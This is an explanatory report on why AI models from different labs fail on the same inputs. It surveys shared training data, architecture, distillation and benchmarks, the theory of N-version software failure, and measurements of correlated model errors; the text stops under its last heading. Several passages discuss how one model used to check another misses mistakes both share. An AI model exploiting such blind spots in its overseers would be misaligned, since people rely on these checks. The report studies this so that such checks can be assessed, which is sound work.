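# How frontier AI models come to share the same weaknesses

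## What a common weakness is and how a frontier model is made

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. They are trained by a few companies and institutes, called labs, each with its own staff, computers and data. The labs compete and keep much of their work secret, yet their models often fail on the same inputs. These failures could come from something the labs share, such as web text or training methods. They could also arise in any good model that faces the same tasks.

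Multiple-choice tests give a simple example. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models on a 14,042-question version of MMLU, a standard test of academic and professional knowledge. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Pairs from the same company do not account for this, since at equal accuracy they agreed only about two percentage points more often than pairs from different companies.

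A common weakness is a failure that appears on the same inputs in models from several labs. The input may be an exam question, a request for code, or an instruction the model should refuse. These weaknesses matter because companies now use one model to check another's work, and the check misses any mistake that both models make.

Two models can miss the same question with the same wrong answer or with different ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate these cases by measuring how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often their answers match when both are wrong. The 60% figure for MMLU is the second rate.

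Some overlap arises by chance alone. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of joint error as a sum of two terms:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is their error correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when the errors are independent. If two models err on 10% and 5% of inputs, independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of inputs. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, reached when the weaker model repeats every error of the better one. The rate at which two models agree can't replace these measures, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right.

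### Three possible explanations

One explanation for a shared weakness is inheritance, meaning that two models took it from the same data, model, method or people. For example, if a much-copied web page has the wrong date for a battle and two labs collect that page for training, both labs' models may repeat the error.

Convergence does not require a shared source, because the task or the world leads both models to the same solution. Suppose two labs trained models on English text with no documents in common. If most of the doctors in both collections were men, both models might treat an unnamed doctor as a man. Convergence is not always easy to distinguish from inheritance. Here, both collections come from the same culture, but no particular document or method passed between the labs.

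The remaining explanation is that the input is hard for any system. A question may be ambiguous, omit a fact needed to answer it, or have the wrong official answer.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Picking on the Same Person* that hiring managers at different companies often agreed on whom to interview long before algorithms were used in hiring. They agreed sometimes because their companies needed the same kind of worker, and sometimes because they had the same social biases.

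The explanations differ in whether replacing a shared ingredient would help. An inherited weakness should shrink when one lab makes the replacement, but a weakness due to convergence would return with the new ingredient. A hard input would stay hard until models improve or someone repairs the question. The explanations can also combine. For example, a question may be so difficult that every model guesses, while shared training text determines which wrong answer they guess. Difficulty then explains why the models all fail, but it explains why their answers match only if one wrong option is so plausible that models of any origin would choose it.

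### From web text to a released model

A lab begins by gathering text, much of it from the web. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes one large source, Common Crawl, a non-profit's snapshot of billions of web pages. Other organizations publish filtered versions of it. Developers remove duplicates and harmful passages, and choose the mix of code, mathematics and ordinary prose. A data recipe is a corpus together with its filtering, deduplication and mixing.

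In its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest of three size bands (a token is a word or a piece of one). The system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the technical document released with the model in June 2026, describes the training data only in outline, as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Rival labs can keep their mixes private and still draw on the same web pages. Overlapping web text is therefore the first of five channels, or routes by which something shared makes models from different labs alike.

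The text then goes into a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Nearly all large language models use the same network design, the transformer. Its central operation, attention, computes for each token how much to draw on each earlier token, and combines information from them in those proportions. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", drawing heavily on "keys" makes "are" a likelier continuation than "is". Many layers repeat this operation, and the last one produces a probability for every possible next token. Labs vary the details. Google, for instance, fitted its Gemini models to its own chips, as van Duijn and colleagues note. But any limit that comes from the transformer itself would appear in every lab's model, so the shared design is a second channel for common weaknesses.

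The first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. A number called the pretraining seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data, and two labs have no reason to choose the same seed. At each position in the corpus, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. This procedure doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones, so a frequent falsehood shapes the model just as a frequent truth does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months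 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

The resulting base model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Several labs now add a middle stage of training before they turn it into an assistant. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists coding models from four developers, including Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5, that were trained on hundreds of billions of additional tokens, mostly long documents and records of software agents at work. In their technical reports, the developers seldom explain how they built that data.

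Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent, and it draws on three kinds of material:

- Examples. The model trains on pairs of prompts and good responses, still by predicting the next token.
- Preferences. A person or another model picks the better of two responses. The lab either trains a separate reward model to imitate those choices and then trains the assistant to score well with it, or trains the assistant directly on the pairs.
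- Automatically graded tasks. A fixed rule takes the place of the reward model. It might check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether a program passes its tests.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model whose makers published the whole pipeline. Its training includes all three stages, which come after pretraining and a middle stage. Labs may buy examples and judgments from the same contractors, or train on the same public collections of tasks.

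Between rounds of post-training, developers test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, such as MMLU. They continue until the results satisfy them. Benchmarks also influence development, because labs that try to raise the same scores work on the same abilities and may neglect the same gaps. Benchmark questions can also leak into training data, in which case a model may reproduce answers that were in its training data.

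Staff and methods move between labs, and this affects all these stages. An engineer who changes employers brings habits along, such as a way of filtering web pages or writing instructions for the people who judge responses. Published papers and code spread methods even when nobody changes jobs.

### Distillation and synthetic data

The two remaining channels both involve text that models write. Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or rewritten. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The two overlap a good deal. Van Duijn and colleagues treat distillation as a special case of synthetic data, where a stronger model writes the data and the aim is to transfer its abilities.

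Distillation can be done without synthetic text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes both a looser everyday sense of the term and the original, technical one, in which the student matches the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token. If the teacher gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "were" 0.15, the student learns both numbers, and it can do so from text that people wrote. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a lab has for its own models but usually not for a rival's. A lab that can only buy a rival's responses sees one sampled token at each position, so distillation becomes ordinary training with the teacher's text as the examples.

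A model can also generate synthetic data without a separate teacher. For example, it can attempt many mathematics problems and train on the solutions that pass a check.

Training on a rival's outputs, the third channel, carries a mistake directly from one lab's model into another's, whereas a mistake in shared synthetic data can start in a model that belongs to neither lab and reach both through a dataset they both use. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that synthetic data inherits the failings of the model that generated it, including invented facts and faulty reasoning, and that this model may reproduce benchmark questions it has memorized. Synthetic data and benchmarks therefore count here as one channel, the fourth, and staff and methods as the fifth.

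### Where the question came from

The worry predates today's frontier models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. They called this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice that leaves a whole crop vulnerable to a single pathogen. Their argument, however, doesn't depend on an outside shock like a pathogen. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it.

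If both firms use the same algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have judged the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would rationally adopt whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither adopted it. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also assumes that a firm hiring second does better when the firm ahead of it is less accurate.

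Researchers disagree about how much harm monoculture causes in practice. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that it makes a person more likely to be rejected everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the total loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that the danger there is not severe.

Also in 2021, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford extended the concern to foundation models in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. Developers train these models on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. The group observed that almost all leading language systems of the time started from one of a few such models. They warned of "single points of failure", because every adapted system inherits the defects of its base model. That argument does not carry over directly to labs that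 each pretrain their own base model. If those labs' models share weaknesses, the source must be something the labs have in common in their data, design or methods.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues cover that case with their component-sharing hypothesis. They extended the idea of monoculture from identical systems to systems built in similar ways, and proposed that systems which share components, such as training data, will more often all fail the same person. To measure this, they divide the observed rate at which every system fails a person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. If two systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, for example, both would wrongly reject the same applicant 1% of the time if their failures were independent, so an observed rate of 3% gives a ratio of 3. They tested the hypothesis in experiments that varied what the systems shared. For frontier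 models, with inputs in place of applicants, the hypothesis is that inheritance produces common weaknesses.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theoretical argument can show that a mechanism would produce common weaknesses under stated assumptions, but it does not establish that real training meets those assumptions.

Measurements of released models show how much their weaknesses overlap and which models share them, but they are weak evidence of the cause. Models that are alike in one respect tend to be alike in others. Two labs with overlapping web text, for example, also use transformers and aim at the same benchmarks. The test can also create a pattern. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models got right or wrong together. The strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer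 letters, and that pattern depended on one small model.

Records such as technical papers, legal filings and employment histories can prove that two labs shared something, and sometimes when, but not that the shared thing caused a weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data and development as limited and inconsistent, so a missing record is poor evidence that two labs worked separately. Reports of single cases can be stronger evidence if the detail is odd enough. Inheritance is by far the most likely explanation when two models repeat the same peculiar invention, one that no task would push a model toward, but only one of several possible explanations when they repeat a popular misconception. Even a convincing case doesn't show how often the same thing happens.

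Controlled experiments come closest to establishing cause. A researcher trains models that differ in only one ingredient and checks whether their errors are correlated. But developing a frontier model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most of these experiments use much smaller models, and researchers must infer whether the results apply to frontier models.

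## Why separately built models can fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced the question of whether separately built systems fail independently before large language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system acts on the output that most versions give. This protects against a mistake in any one version. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in a million. Engineers used this method in aircraft controls and railway signals, so it mattered whether the failures were independent.

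### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate teams are not enough. They imagined a large population of programmers who could write the program, and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose version would fail on input x. Pick two versions at random. On a given input, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that the program meets in use gives

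P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. E[θ]² is the rate at which versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if θ is the same on practically every input. If some inputs are harder than others, even versions written in complete isolation will fail together more often than E[θ]².

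Suppose the probability θ that a randomly chosen version fails is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 10%. An average version then fails on 5.9% of inputs. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.059², or 0.35%, of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, and nearly all of these joint failures are on the harder 10% of inputs. Voting doesn't help much, because the majority of three versions still fails on 5.0% of inputs, compared with 1.0% if failures were independent.

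The programmers in this example share only the task, so correlated failure alone does not prove inheritance. It doesn't rule inheritance out either, because θ depends on the population of programmers. If they had all learned geometry from a textbook with an error, θ would be high on the inputs the error affects, and the equation would be the same. A "hard" input in this model is one on which many versions fail, for whatever reason.

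### Experiments with separately written programs

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to check fifteen conditions, many of them geometric, on a set of radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They accepted a program once it passed 200 random tests, and used a different 200 for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

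The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, which suggests that the shared faults did not come from habits students picked up at one university.

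Some of the common faults were subtle. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is 0. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result in borderline cases because the comparison has limited precision. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts they had found hardest, their answers were similar, as one would expect if Eckhardt and Lee are right.

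Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and tests may catch the mistakes that only one programmer makes and miss those that several make. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Labs that test their models on the same benchmarks could see a similar effect.

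Algirdas Avizienis, one of the two researchers who had proposed N-version programming, disputed the result along with three of his former students. They blamed the casual methods of the students who wrote the programs and argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, Avizienis and his colleagues had removed 82 faults from six versions of a program before accepting them, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

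Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this study had counted faults without reporting whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Counting faults does not show how often programs fail together. In their own data, seemingly unrelated faults had made programs fail on the same input, while the cosine mistake had made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which, like theirs, rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of their critics, belonged to the group that carried out the NASA study.

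Voting can still improve reliability when failures are correlated. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority votes among three of the students' programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some trios did worse than some single programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models running in software that lets them write and test programs. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models, from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and asked each agent to write one version of the program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screening. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with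 115 expected if they had failed independently. When both programs in a pair had failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system and 87 of 158 pairs from different systems.

Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This shortcut is easy to take, so the models could have arrived at it separately. But current models can do the task, since the eleven accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent never failed. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training text as one confounder, and their design can't separate its effect from that of a tempting mistake.

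### Methods that fail in different places

Eckhardt and Lee drew all versions from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ₁ or θ₂, and the same reasoning gives

P(both fail) = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

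The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, which makes joint failures rarer than they would be if failures were independent. Suppose one method fails on 9% of geometric inputs and 1% of arithmetic ones, the other fails on 1% of geometric inputs and 9% of arithmetic ones, and the two kinds of input are equally common. Each method fails on 5% of inputs overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of inputs, but here both fail on only 0.09%.

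Using a second model from another lab may not make joint failures rarer than they would be if the two models failed independently. For that, the second model has to do well where the first does badly, and labs that train on similar text and aim at the same benchmarks are unlikely to produce such a pair by accident. Ghanem (2026) notes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the covariance between two systems' failures cannot be negative if both fail more often as some common difficulty increases. Ghanem adds that changing vendors usually leaves the overlap in public training text untouched.

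### Adding a shared component

Now suppose that the two models may share a component B, such as a dataset, and let q(B) be the probability that a model built with B gets a question wrong. If each lab draws its own component independently, both models fail with probability (E[q(B)])². If they use the same one, both fail with probability E[q(B)²]. The difference between these is the variance of q(B), which cannot be negative, so

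E[q(B)²] ≥ (E[q(B)])²

Suppose two labs each train a model on a dataset that has a 10% chance of being bad for any given question, perhaps because it repeats a false claim. A model gets the question wrong 80% of the time if its data is bad and 5% of the time otherwise. Each model then errs on 12.5% of questions whether or not the labs share a dataset, so a lab that tested only its own model would see no difference. But both models err on the same question 1.6% of the time with separate datasets and 6.6% of the time with a shared one.

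This is the same algebra as Eckhardt and Lee's, with the variation now in the component instead of the input. For that reason, a joint error rate on its own cannot tell the two apart. They can also occur together. Let q(x, B) be the failure probability on input x with component B, and m its overall average. If two models share B and otherwise fail independently, then

P(both fail) = m² + V_inputs + V_component

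V_inputs is the variance in difficulty across inputs, after averaging over the components a lab might have used. V_component is the variance that the choice of component causes on a single input, averaged over inputs. If each lab drew its own component independently, V_component would disappear from the equation, but V_inputs would remain.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how far several models that must all train on one dataset can avoid failing together. Their models are much simpler than language models. Each sorts inputs into two classes and trains on examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A model may misclassify an input because the dataset represents that input badly, and then almost any training run on the dataset will fail on it. The error may instead come from an unlucky random seed, in which case a new seed will probably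 help.

Their main result applies to learning methods whose prediction on an input depends mostly on the seed and hardly at all on which dataset they received. Let r be an upper limit on the probability that two runs with the same seed but separately drawn datasets disagree about the input, and let q be the probability that a single run gets it wrong. If q is below one half, then k runs on one dataset, each with a new seed, all get the input wrong with probability at most

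(2q + √r)^k

This bound holds with probability at least 1 − √r over the choice of dataset. For example, if q = 0.05 and r = 0.01, then for at least 90% of datasets, the probability that three runs all fail is at most 0.8%.

Retraining a model with a different random seed doesn't add information that the dataset lacks. Suppose a rare group makes up a fraction p of the population. A dataset of 1/p examples has about a 37% chance of containing no member of the group, in which case all k models trained on it may misclassify the same person. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as many examples. Let γ be the highest acceptable probability that all k models fail on the same input. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems, every accurate learning method needs a dataset whose size grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ).

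The theorems do not cover large pretrained models, but the distinction between data and seeds still applies to them. Rival labs' models probably already have whatever protection comes from using different pretraining seeds, but they would still be affected by gaps and falsehoods in the web text they share.

### From pairs of models to larger groups

Researchers often summarize how much two models' errors overlap with the error correlation ρ. The formula for joint error given earlier follows from the definition of ρ. Let E₁ equal 1 when the first model errs and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ the same way for the second. Their averages are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both models err, so its average is P(both wrong). The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which is P(both wrong) − p₁p₂. A correlation is a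 covariance divided by both standard deviations, which here are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Therefore, P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each err on 10% of inputs, the share of inputs on which both err is 1% plus ρ times 9%, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That share is 1.0% when ρ is 0, 3.3% when it is 0.26, and 4.2% when it is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Eckhardt and Lee's model can produce correlations of this size without any inheritance. In the example where a tenth of the inputs were hard, the correlation is 0.39.

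The correlation ρ also depends on the models' accuracy. If one model fails on 10% of inputs and another on 5%, both can fail together on at most 5%, so ρ cannot exceed 0.69. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could describe failures whose probability varies from input to input.

For three or more models, even the full set of pairwise correlations is not enough to determine the all-wrong rate. Consider two groups of three models, each tested on 100 questions:

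| Models that err | Questions, group 1 | Questions, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 76 |
| Exactly one | 12 (4 for each model) | 21 (7 for each model) |
| Exactly two | 9 (3 for each pair) | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 3 |

In both groups, each model gets 10 questions wrong and each pair of models has 3 of those questions in common, so the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.22. But the share of questions that every model gets wrong is 0% in group 1 and 3% in group 2.

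*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that, for three or more models, each model's error rate and the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models are wrong together. For example, if the models' errors are independent, we can list every combination of models that could be wrong, including the case where none are. We can then subtract the same small probability from each combination with an odd number of wrong models and add it to each with an even number. This changes how often all the models are wrong together, but leaves every model's error rate and every pairwise correlation the same.

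Chen also describes a mechanism that pairwise correlations capture poorly. Every model errs on a fraction π of questions, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability a. The probability that all n models err on a question is then π + (1 − π)aⁿ. If π is 2% and a is 8%, two models both err on 2.6% of questions and ten models all err on 2.0%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 2%. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that Chen fits to the error rates and pairwise correlations alone, would wrongly predict that the rate keeps falling toward zero. The 2% could be questions with wrong official answers, or questions on which every lab's data contains the same falsehood.

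### Telling inheritance from a hard input

One test is to compare inputs of equal difficulty. If hard inputs explain all of the overlap, two models' errors should be independent within each level of difficulty, and any remaining correlation points to something the models share. Difficulty has to be measured from outside the group of models, though, because if it were based on their average error rate, a question they all got wrong after learning the same falsehood from the web would count as hard. Human error rates are an alternative, but what is hard for people is not always hard for models.

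Matching wrong answers can also be a sign of inheritance, but this test can mislead. As the circle mistake shows, an easy shortcut can lead many programs to the same wrong result.

Researchers can make a more specific prediction when they suspect a particular shared component. If two labs' models learned a wrong date from the same dataset, both should get that date wrong but do no worse than usual on equally obscure dates. Models of similar accuracy that weren't trained on the dataset should get the date right more often.

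The most direct way to test whether a shared component causes two models to fail on the same inputs is to replace that component in only one of them. If the component accounts for much of the overlap, the models should fail together less often, even if each model's own error rate stays about the same. This test works only if the replacement is independent of the original. Two training corpora filtered from the same web crawl may repeat the same falsehoods, so replacing one with the other could leave a shared weakness in place even though it came from the training data.

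## How often models from different companies make the same errors

Researchers have put the same questions to hundreds of released models and compared their answers, mostly on multiple-choice tests. Anyone can make this kind of comparison, whereas only a lab can replace one ingredient of a frontier model and retrain it.

### Matching wrong answers

Kim and colleagues made three comparisons, one of which produced the MMLU figure of about 60% agreement when both models are wrong. Another covered 349 openly available models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. Most of the leaderboard's questions have ten options, so two models that picked wrong options at random would match about 13% of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same option 42% of the time on average, and every pair matched more often than the random rate.

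Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate how the agreement rate changes with one feature of a model pair while the other features stay fixed. The MMLU answers came from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
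| Change if both models come from one company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if both have the same architecture | +7.6 points | not measured |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, the accuracy of a pair of models made about six times as much difference to how often they made the same errors as whether one company owned both. The HELM column leaves out architecture because companies often don't disclose it for proprietary models.

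The random baselines assume that every wrong option is equally attractive, which is rarely true of a well-written test. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the models that err, and the other two attract 15% each. Two models that err independently would then choose the same wrong option 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 2 × 0.15²). Tempting options could therefore account for much of the 60% agreement.

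Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of these (99.87%). Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that linked the two models. One might be a version of the other, or the leaderboard might have stored one model's answers under both names, but the answers alone don't show which.

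### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

The rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Error correlation accounts for that, but it doesn't distinguish between two models giving the same wrong answer and giving different ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that accounts for both, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA).

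The calculation starts with the observed agreement, c_obs, which is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For a single question, this chance is the sum of P₁(o)P₂(o) over all the options, where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. Comparing only the models' top answers would count a 49–51 split between two options and a 51–49 split as a disagreement, although the probabilities are nearly identical.

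The observed agreement then has to be compared with what independent models would produce. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let n be the number of options. If each model spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, independent models would agree at the rate

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

When n varies between questions, Goel and colleagues use the average of 1/(n − 1). CAPA is the agreement beyond this rate, as a share of the most that is possible:

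CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. For example, two models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, with full confidence, would agree on 81.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 87%, CAPA is 0.30.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using two collections of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. This excluded most pairs in which one model was adapted from the other. Average CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both collections and within their individual subject categories. The rise was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. Post-training could be the cause,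 although these models also differ from base models in other ways.

### Questions that every model misses

Pairwise figures don't determine how often a whole group fails, so Chen counted group failures directly. The group had 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open-weight models. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with no answer options, every model missed the same 17 (5.2%). The best model got 16.4% of the problems wrong, so these 17 made up almost a third of its errors.

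A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1%, and a more detailed version that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 shared failures, and Chen's 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The prediction also depends heavily on the type of correlation used. Ordinary correlations between right-or-wrong scores predicted 0.16%, which would make the observed rate 32 times the prediction instead of about 2.5 times, but Chen identified that larger gap as an artifact of the calculation.

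Other tests without answer options gave similar rates. All 67 models missed the same 13 of 298 problems from a harder mathematics set (4.4%), and 18 models all missed the same 5 of 63 competitive programming problems (7.9%).

Some of the 17 problems may not be real failures. Chen's program compared each final answer with the official one, so a wrong official answer, or a right answer in an unexpected form, would count against every model. An earlier grading program, which Chen replaced, had misstated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

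### Whether a different developer helps

A company that uses one model to check another should choose models from different developers if such models share fewer errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 open-weight models from five families. The models judged whether claims from five datasets were true, and two models made a joint error when both accepted the same false claim.

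Gorbett and colleagues measured the drop in error correlation, from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, using probes rather than the models' written answers. The probes are simple classifiers trained to read a true-or-false verdict from a model's internal activity. The joint error rate hardly changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

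A lower correlation helped so little because it reduces only part of the joint error rate. Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the three families with more than one model, so that every model could appear in both same-family and cross-family pairs. For the type of probe behind the 0.36 and 0.26 figures, the part of the joint error rate that comes from correlation was 4.9% for same-family pairs and 3.8% for cross-family pairs. The part that independent errors would produce stayed near 5%. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the one-point gain from switching families is small compared with the effect of choosing a particular model.

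Chen found a similarly small difference in the answers of 15 current models from nine providers. On a mix of easier tests, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

Kim and colleagues simulated how such overlap could affect job applicants. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were random and independent. Firms would want some of this overlap, because accurate rankings of the same applicants for the same job should resemble each other.

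### Code, law and forecasting

Most results on code show that programs from different models tend to fail together, as programs by different people did in older experiments. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs from twelve models for 224 problems in five programming languages. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, or 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

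Nogueira and colleagues also read the faulty programs and found that those failing different tests often had the same underlying fault, so counting shared test failures can miss shared mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Models with similar scores also tended to give similar answers, whichever company made them. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

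Forecasting produced the highest correlation, but the figure is misleading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and found an average correlation of 0.77 between models' errors.

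That calculation subtracts the same outcome from both models' forecasts, so their errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of the events happen, and two models' forecasts each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each model's forecasts have a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. The same problem affects the third comparison by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs. For each pair of models, they subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, and they found a correlation of about 0.65.

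All three models in Spiro erred in the same direction, overestimating the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Similarity in open-ended writing

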